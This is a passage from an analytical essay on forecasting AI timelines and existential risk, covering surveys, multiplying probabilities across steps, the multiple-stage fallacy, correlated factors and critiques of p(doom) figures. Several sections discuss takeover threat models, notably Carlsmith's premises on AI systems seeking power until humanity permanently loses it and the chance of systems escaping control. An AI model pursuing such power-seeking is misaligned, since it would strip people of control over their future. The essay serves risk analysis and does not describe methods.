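| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | above 50% |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | 10% to 20% |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field, by 2030 | expects it |
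| Panel experts, spring 2026 | General intelligence as the panel defines it, by 2039 | about 20% |

### Why agreement counts for less than it seems

Surveys capture only the views of people who agree to answer. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom 20 (80%) saw automated AI research as a top risk. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on the views of those who weren't interviewed, though it is unlikely to be near either extreme. Field and colleagues also found many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through other participants, so their sample probably underrepresents researchers who consider the topic unimportant. Most of Epoch AI's volunteers came from the audience of an AI newsletter, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely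 bad outcome.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as the choice of respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by staff, compares two questions from a large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two descriptions overlap heavily. Different framings of a single definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

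Forecasters also learn from the same evidence and from each other. Lifland and colleagues give METR's assessment as the biggest reason for their new dates, and Patel also cites it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people revising their forecasts after reading the assessment and worries that some are overreacting. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports that Christiano's interview gave him another reason to expect AI sooner. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), only one of the forecasters it covers moved to an earlier date during 2025, but all those who revised their forecasts between January and April 2026 moved to earlier dates.

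A standard formula shows how much this overlap matters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho), their average is as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between forecasters, 25 of them provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand provide only about as much as 2. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of superintelligence, but it is probably high, because no forecaster has seen the event and most rely on the same few trends. Adding another forecaster who has read the same reports therefore helps very little, whereas a new experiment could help a lot. Anyone who has already taken METR's assessment into account would be counting it twice if they updated again when a forecaster cited it as a reason for shorter timelines.

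## How to multiply the steps without error

Surveys rarely ask how likely one step is given another, so anyone who wants a probability for the whole chain has to multiply their own estimates using the chain rule. Published estimates for such chains range from less than 1% to more than 70%. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, and part comes from forecasting different events. The rest comes from mistakes in choosing the steps and estimating their probabilities.

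### Three published chains

Nielsen regarded both ends of his three-factor estimate, 0.2% and just over 70%, as extreme positions. For a moderate person, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* suggests probabilities of 0.2 to 0.8 for human-level machines, the same for rapid self-improvement, and 0.3 to 0.8 for a transformed world. The product ranges from about 1% to 50%, so two moderate people can still differ by a factor of about 40.

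In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

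| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
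| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Small increases in the premises' probabilities are enough to do that. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the product. With low and high values for every premise, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%, and even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood.

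This chain requires neither recursive self-improvement nor superintelligence, and it covers only one kind of very large outcome, so it cannot replace the four steps. But its last four premises multiply to only about 10%, which shows how much can still go right after the technology arrives.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4%, the lowest estimate. They wrote for a contest whose judges put the chance at roughly 10% to 45%.

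| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
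| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The event at the end of this chain requires much more than general intelligence. AI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and people have to deploy it at scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that an expensive superhuman system would not count. Someone could therefore accept all ten probabilities and still think superintelligence quite likely by 2043. The probabilities of the first two steps, which come closest to general intelligence at any price, multiply to 24%.

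The 16% for running costs lowers the result more than any other step, and it depends on how much computation a brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and conclude that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for matching a brain, $15,000 of hardware, is less than 60 cents an hour over three years of constant use, before electricity. On that estimate the cost step is nearly certain. Raising it to 90% raises the probability of the whole chain to 2.2%. If progress since 2023 also justifies 95% for the algorithms and 90% for fast learning, the probability rises to 8%. It stays that low because robots, factories and the five possible derailments together multiply the result by about 0.10.

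The probability of those derailments also depends on timing. A 30% risk of a derailing war over twenty years, spread evenly, is only about 9% over five. If the algorithms, robots and factories were all ready by 2028, the probability of avoiding such a war should be about 91% instead of 70%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that the arrival of such AI would make war more likely, because countries without it would fear ruin. Both effects are plausible, and a single number for this step has to average over early and late arrivals.

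### The multiple-stage fallacy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". Yudkowsky thinks this makes such frameworks untrustworthy. He describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a person lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. One can divide almost any event into stages, so the method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen.

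Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages, from the early "free-for-all" to the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination, whereas Silver's numbers for the last two stages implied 25%.

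Yudkowsky describes three errors that usually go together:

- **Unconditional probabilities.** The forecaster should imagine a world in which every earlier stage succeeded, and ask about the next stage there. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because supposing a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing one.
- **Missing alternatives.** The outcome might happen without some of the listed stages. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered in Silver's case.
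- **Middling probabilities.** People are reluctant to say 95% or 99%, particularly if they have read about overconfidence, so each extra stage lowers the result.

Trump's victory doesn't by itself prove that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy* locates the error in the claim that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each of the last two. Changing only the combined chance of passing those two, from 25% to 75%, raises the forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%. If the chances at the first four stages also rise with each win, from 50% to 60%, then 70%, then 80%, the forecast becomes 12.6%.

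That is close to Silver's own later view. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying 2% or 5% was too low, but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he blamed the lack of a statistical model behind the early forecasts, not multiplication.

The obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that the product rule is a theorem, so it gives the right answer for any number of stages if the conditional probabilities are right, and only people's use of it can go wrong. A reader of Nielsen's essay challenged him on this point by proposing an extra step between rapid self-improvement and a transformed world, namely that the machines care about the physical world instead of withdrawing into virtual ones. Nielsen answered that splitting a factor in two changes nothing, because the two parts must multiply to the original. The reader replied that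 someone who followed the essay's habits would give each part its own range of 0.2 to 0.9. This would lower the bottom of Nielsen's range from 0.2% to 0.04% and the top from 73% to 66%, without any new information about machines.

Nielsen is right about probability, though people do behave as the reader describes. Their exchange suggests estimating a factor whole, then as the product of two parts, and checking whether the answers agree. Carlsmith did something like this by compressing the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is also about 5%. This check was weak because Carlsmith already knew the first answer and tried to keep the versions consistent.

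Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He points out that all his probabilities were conditional, as he noted in a footnote, and that he knew of no other route to revival with a serious chance of working. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine earlier successes as vividly as if one had seen them. He also concedes that his first version had so many "other" categories that it gave unspecified problems alone a 75% chance of ruining the plan.

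Kaufman's best evidence is that businesses routinely use staged estimates to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and that these work better than guessing the total. But businesses can measure the rate at each stage. If 1,000 people open an order form and 300 complete it, the 30% is already conditional, because it is calculated only from people who reached the form. No one has comparable data on what happens after a civilisation automates AI research. In the comments on one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, remembered the top forecasters using the method constantly. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the view that the method is useful to people who apply it carefully.

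Yudkowsky advises against ever listing the steps and multiplying their probabilities. This goes too far, since a forecaster who refuses to list the steps still has to believe something about them. Carlsmith notes that stating an argument in fewer premises can hide how many things it requires, and that some outcomes do require many things.

### Steps that share a cause

Using unconditional probabilities is the costliest of the three errors for the AI chain, because the same unknown facts affect several steps. Suppose there are two kinds of world, equally likely, and we can't tell which one we live in. In an easy world each of the four steps has a 90% chance of happening. In a hard world each has a 10% chance. Anyone asked about a single step should answer 50%, and four factors of 0.5 multiply to about 6%. The correct answer is more than five times as high:

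½ × 0.9^4 + ½ × 0.1^4 = 0.33

Every success is evidence that we live in an easy world, so the later steps deserve much more than 50%:

| Step | Chance of an easy world, given earlier successes | Conditional probability of this step | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.82 | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 37% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.90 | 33% |

The uncertainty is almost entirely about the first step. A forecaster who writes 0.5 four times has counted one doubt four times.

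For AI, the shared fact might be whether systems can learn well from few examples and slow feedback. If they can, they will probably be better at directing research, pick up other kinds of work sooner, and need fewer experiments to develop new technology. Someone who doubts all four steps for this reason should count the doubt once, at the first step it affects, and assume it is resolved when estimating the later steps.

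The size of the correction depends on how different the worlds are. If each step has a 70% chance in easy worlds and a 30% chance in hard ones, the naive product is still 6%, but the true figure is only 12%. The illustration with 90% and 10% is therefore a reason to check, but it doesn't justify multiplying every low forecast by five.

Dependence can also push the answer down. For two steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between them, the exact result is:

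P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) discusses this problem for AI agents that carry out long tasks, where multiplying the confidence scores for each action ignores the links between actions. In its example, two steps both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. The chance that both succeed is 50%, but multiplying gives 25%. If each step still had a 50% chance but the correlation between them were −0.4, the chance that both succeed would be 15%.

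Success at one step in the AI chain could make a later step less likely. For example, a sudden acceleration in AI research could frighten governments into stopping it before superintelligence arrives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included negative links like this, because they expect regulation and war to become more likely once general intelligence is close. They also included positive links, and assumed that chip factories and power plants would be built far faster than they would otherwise have predicted. So it is unfair to say they forgot to condition later steps on earlier ones, although they may have conditioned too little.

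The same supposition can also change people's estimates by very different amounts. In METR's pilot survey, supposing that AI could outdo people at long research projects more than doubled the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration but barely moved the experts'. The experts may already have expected such AI, or they may have failed to imagine it fully, and we can't tell which from the medians.

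The safest procedure is to describe a few kinds of world, multiply the probabilities of the steps within each, and then take a weighted average of the products. Choosing the worlds and their weights is still difficult, but the forecaster can see what the steps have in common. Averaging each step's probability across worlds before multiplying loses that information.

### Paths left out and paths added

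Even a perfect product misses the cases in which the final event happens without all the listed steps, and a forecaster who cares about that event has to add them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this out for human extinction and other permanent disasters. With E for such an ending and C for a specified AI catastrophe that might lead to it, the total is:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

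The last term covers, for example, a gradual and permanent loss of human power without any single catastrophe. Suppose the full four-step chain has a 20% chance. If very large outcomes still have a 10% chance when some step fails, perhaps because cheap AI of roughly human ability transforms the economy, their total chance is 28% (20% plus 10% of the remaining 80%).

Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound because the premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even if the commercial incentives were weak, or systems that fall short of the definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, because they seem unlikely and most of the worry disappears if a premise is false. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that their steps are general enough to cover nearly all routes. That is reasonable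 for the steps about chips and electricity, but less so for the requirement that AI learn faster than people, since a system that learned slowly could still be copied a million times afterward.

Chains also tend to leave out repeated chances. Estimating the probability that "the" system will escape control, for example, assumes that there is only one system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tells assessors to consider how often a step could occur during the period, as well as how steps affect one another. If each release of a powerful system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, twenty independent releases have a 64% chance of causing at least one. Real releases wouldn't be fully independent, because developers would learn from near misses and because a hidden flaw might affect all of them or none.

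*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two arguments about catastrophe. In Carlsmith's, six things must all be true for catastrophe to happen, while Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that any one of several conditions is enough, so survival requires a long list of successes. Every chain can be written either way, so the form of the argument can't settle which view is right. Carlsmith's appendix restates the six premises as six chances to avoid disaster, and the total probability of catastrophe remains about 5%. The estimate depends on how likely each failure is after the others have been avoided.

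Listing many paths to catastrophe can lead to the opposite error from the multiple-stage fallacy, which is to overestimate the chance that at least one of them happens. Suppose four dangers each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 94%. But if the 50% is again an average over two kinds of world, with each danger at 90% in one and 10% in the other, the chance is 67%. The shared cause lowers the probability here, whereas it raised the probability of the long chain.

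People can also inflate a list of paths by naming the same one twice. A single event could involve an engineered virus, misuse by terrorists and loss of control over biological design tools, so listing these as three separate dangers could count that event three times. To add paths correctly, a forecaster should estimate the chance of each new path only in the cases that the earlier ones left out. Most real arguments combine required steps with alternative paths. For instance, a disaster might need either two failures together or one of a different kind.

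### How people judge chains and lists

Psychologists have tested what people do when they don't calculate, and the errors go both ways. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel offered people pairs of bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. The bets had almost the same chance of winning:

| Bet | True chance | What most people did |
|---|---|---|
| Draw seven red marbles in a row, when 90% are red | 48% | Preferred it to the single draw |
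| Draw one red marble, when half are red | 50% | – |
| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries, when 10% are red | 52% | Preferred the single draw to it |

People returned each marble before drawing again. The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw and don't adjust enough for the other six. They therefore overestimate the chance that every step in a long chain happens and underestimate the chance that at least one of many alternatives does. A person who looks at the AI story as a whole, finds each step fairly believable and calls the ending likely may be making this mistake, which multiplying the probabilities of the steps would correct.

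People usually give a category a lower probability than the total they give its parts, because spelling out the parts reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had various causes. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

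This affects chains because a list of steps is also a list of ways to fail. People given ten steps think of wars, pandemics, factory shortages and regulators, and assign each some probability, but they don't examine the ways to succeed. A vivid scenario with many routes to superintelligence has the opposite effect. Neither effect proves that the longer list is wrong. The students who considered natural causes of death separately came closer to the true share, which was about 92% of deaths.

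*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk that roughly tests how splitting a question into steps changes the answer. Assuming that general intelligence gets built, respondents estimated the probability of each of six premises, modified from Carlsmith's, and also directly estimated the probability that out-of-control AI would then cause a catastrophe. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while the averages for the six premises multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question lowered the answer by a fifth to a quarter, a much smaller effect than warnings about the multiple-stage fallacy might suggest. The comparison is imperfect because the product of average answers can differ from the average of each person's own product.

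### When the factors themselves are uncertain

A forecaster may be unsure not just whether a step will happen, but what probability to give it. Suppose three independent factors could each be 0.01 or 0.99, with equal chances. The average of each is 0.5, and the average of the product is 12.5%. Yet in most cases the product is tiny:

| Factors equal to 0.99 | Chance of this case | Product |
|---|---|---|
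| All three | 1 in 8 | 97% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 0.98% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.01% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.0001% |

The median is below 1%, and the product is below 1% in seven cases out of eight. One small factor makes the whole product small, and large factors can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 1.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applies this to the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Scientists often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of suitable planets that develop life. In a simplified example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1, the midpoint, gives a chance of one in a billion per star,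 or 100 expected civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10^44. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with real estimates, repeatedly drawing each factor at random from published values and multiplying the factors together. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but the expected number was below one in 30% of draws. The mean is a poor guide to whether we are alone because a few draws with enormous numbers of civilisations dominate it.

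*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used the same method. It picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six premises, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting risks were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. Their geometric mean, found by multiplying the results and taking a root instead of adding them and dividing, was 1.6%. The essay presents this as the best estimate of the risk, whereas multiplying the average answers for each premise gives 18.7%.

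The figure of 1.6% is wrong as a probability of catastrophe. Suppose there are three factors, each either 0.01 or 0.99, and 800 worlds in the proportions of the table. A hundred of those worlds have a risk of 97% and produce 97 catastrophes, and the other 700 produce about three. That makes 100 catastrophes in 800 worlds, or 12.5%, which is exactly the mean. An insurer who based prices on the median would go bankrupt. The essay concedes that one could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds.

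The analogy with aliens fails here. Sandberg and colleagues wanted the chance that *none* of 100 billion stars has a civilisation, which isn't proportional to the average number of civilisations. The AI chain concerns a single event, so uncertainty about its probability averages out. Someone who finds 1% and 99% equally plausible should give the event a 50% chance. The mean is the right figure for a bet, an insurance premium or a decision that people have to make before they learn more.

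We can use the median and the rest of the distribution to judge what kind of world we probably live in, and how much we could gain by finding out. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units, and a safeguard that costs 5 would prevent it entirely. At a 12.5% risk the expected loss is 12.5, so the safeguard is worth buying even though it is probably unnecessary. Now suppose research could first reveal which row of the table is true. People would buy the safeguard only in the worst case, and their average cost, including the small risks they accepted, would fall from 5 to about 1. The research would therefore be worth up to 4 units, almost as much as the safeguard costs. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues persuasively for spending far more on learning whether the risk is high or low, and finds that the most informative premise is whether people could contain a system that was trying to gain power.

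Its distribution still depends on the premises being independent, and the essay itself calls the method "incredibly brittle" when they are linked. If the three factors in the example always moved together, half of the worlds would have a risk of 97%, and the mean would be 49% instead of 12.5%. Drawing each answer from a different respondent removes any such link. A person who thinks alignment is hard may also think containment is hard, but the simulation will often pair that person's view of alignment with another respondent's optimism about containment. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers before looking at the spread would keep the links that people believe in.

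## Stating the uncertainty in numbers

Suppose a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps and gets a 20% chance of very large outcomes by 2040. This figure is a degree of belief rather than the share of cases in which the outcomes occur, because there will be only one 2040. People usually explain degrees of belief with a bet. Someone whose degree of belief is 20% should think $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

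### What a single probability is good for

Other people can score a probability once they know the result. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a probability of about 6% to Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by that date. The 6% will score 0.004 if no such AI arrives in time and 0.88 if it does, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. The author had to define "powerful AI" more precisely before anyone could score Anthropic's prediction, but still gives the company some credit for making one.

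Numbers also make beliefs easier to compare. People interpret words for probability very differently, so two forecasters who both say "unlikely" may disagree without noticing. The essay *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, cites a survey in which 23 NATO officers said what they took such words to mean.

The essay also imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first would move to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The first estimate rises by a larger factor because that person had given such an attack only a 1% chance, while the second had given it 80%. But the first person's figures contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack, times a one in a thousand chance of extinction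 after it, is one in 100,000, ten times the total that person started with. The essay doesn't mention this mistake, which readers can find only because the first person gave numbers instead of just saying "very unlikely".

Probabilities are also useful in making decisions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a colleague's case for moving from mathematics to AI safety. The colleague argues that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. Here 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, because cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save only about 800,000. The result depends on how much the work lowers the risk, so a fall from 10% to 9.9% saves as many lives in expectation as a fall from 1% to 0.9%.

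### The case against figures for extinction

A personal estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity is often called a p(doom), for "probability of doom". In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years above 10%. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) reports this figure and a range of 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mocks the habit of making up a number when there are too many considerations to keep in mind.

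Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest version of the complaint earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability alone doesn't provide one. For example, if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask to see their evidence.

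Their first argument is that there are no past cases to count. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing in the record resembles extinction caused by AI. The Metaculus employee's essay replies that forecasters often do well without a close match. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast reached 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. Countries have invaded their neighbours many times, so the reply is good for wars but weak for extinction.

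Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage it does. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, but estimates of the brain's computation differ so much that they support opposite conclusions about the cost. The growth equations are a partial theory of the first step, but there is no theory as good for loss of control.

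That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said at most a hundredth of that. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found much the same speculation that other people engage in. The spread is a strong reason not to base a law on any one of these figures, but a weaker reason to stop publishing them, because if the participants had all written "a small but real risk", nobody would have known how much they disagreed.

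Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record can show who is right about rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of outscoring G under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

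This conclusion is too strong, because F and G answer different questions in their calculation. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest make no difference. Larger errors are easier to find. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event happening, so if none happened, that would be strong evidence that 1% was too high. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that a forecaster who did well on this test might be wrong about AI.

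Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect exaggeration. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, which they think pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. They add that scoring rules reward reporting the average of that range, when the median might better express what the forecaster believes. The selection effects are a real concern, but the objection to averages is mistaken, because the average is the right figure for a single event, as the example with three uncertain factors showed.

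Narayanan and Kapoor leave out possible reasons why estimates of extinction risk are too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. A reader answered that, given the uncertainty, the estimates could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a claim about the probability they consider unknowable.

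They also worry that large stakes can overwhelm weak evidence. If extinction is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify any measure. Pascal's wager uses the same reasoning to argue that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence is. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* avoids relying on tiny probabilities by setting a threshold. It says that even a 1% chance that people will develop technology within a decade that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to justify precautions and urgent research. Applying this argument doesn't require an exact figure, only some reason to think the risk is at least 1%. However, the argument doesn't show which precautions are worth taking.

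Choosing between precautions requires an estimate of what each would change, which a p(doom) doesn't provide. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone is sure that engineers will deflect it, the probability of disaster is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission because the risk is low. Climate scientists can estimate a policy's effect by comparing it with a future in which nobody cuts emissions, but AI has no such baseline because companies already try to make their products controllable to sell them.

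Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful if they are well defined. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Their case is therefore strongest against single figures for catastrophe in step 4 and much weaker against well-defined forecasts for step 1, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

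### Broad distributions over dates

Even a reliable probability covers only one deadline, whereas a full distribution shows how likely an event is by every date. Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have broad timelines for AI rather than "short" or "long" ones.

Ord's main reason is that well-informed people disagree. To be confident in a narrow range of years, a forecaster has to think that equally capable people with other ranges almost never understand the question better. Those people also tend to have broad distributions, although the public usually hears only one year from each.

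Daniel Kokotajlo is Ord's best example, because he is famous for expecting AI soon. Ord cites his forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

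Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that at least doubles the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. In August 2026, according to a summary of an interview by the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord still gave 2038 as the median but couldn't rule out such AI within nine months.

A single year hides nearly all of this uncertainty. Ord points out that most people who hear "four years" will think of something like three to five, whereas Kokotajlo's distribution left a 10% chance of waiting more than about 25 years. If the named year passes without the predicted event, the public may conclude that the forecaster was wrong, even if the forecast gave that result a high probability. A single year is also a bad basis for planning. Ord thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within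 five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. Someone who planned only for 2030 would never start the book, while planning only for 2038 would mean ignoring the risk that transformative AI arrives before the book has an effect.

Numerical forecasts are easily misreported, as newspaper coverage of AI timelines shows. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles that treated 2027 as a confident prediction. Some compared the old *most likely* year with a later *median*, which made the change in the forecast look bigger than it was. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. Several articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from a colleague's settings on the project's website. The group admits it had not displayed its earlier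 medians prominently.

Forecasters still have to update a broad distribution when evidence arrives. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's medians for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier, so Kokotajlo's estimate of 2030 was soon out of date. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

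Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. As with the expert panel's dates, readers have to allow for the condition before comparing these forecasts with others. For example, a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent an event would lower a 60% forecast to 45%.

Ord's argument from disagreement depends on whom a forecaster counts as a peer. If one expert gives a 60% chance by 2030 and another gives 10%, their average is 35%, but three more experts who copied the 10% would lower it to 20%. The argument is a good reason to avoid a narrow range, but it can't determine the exact shape of the distribution.

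### Belief and Plausibility

A distribution has a further weakness, which it shares with a single probability. It may look the same whether the forecaster has a great deal of evidence or almost none. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a remedy from evidence theory. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die on which three sides are visible. One has a star and two are blank. Three different questions about the next roll have three different answers:

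- How strong is the evidence for a star? One side out of six certainly has one, so the *Belief* in a star is 1/6.
- How much of the die could still show a star? Only two sides certainly can't, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6.
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has one, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is the part about which we know nothing. Lohn records such a state as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). The die gives (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). The other quantities follow from these:

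Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

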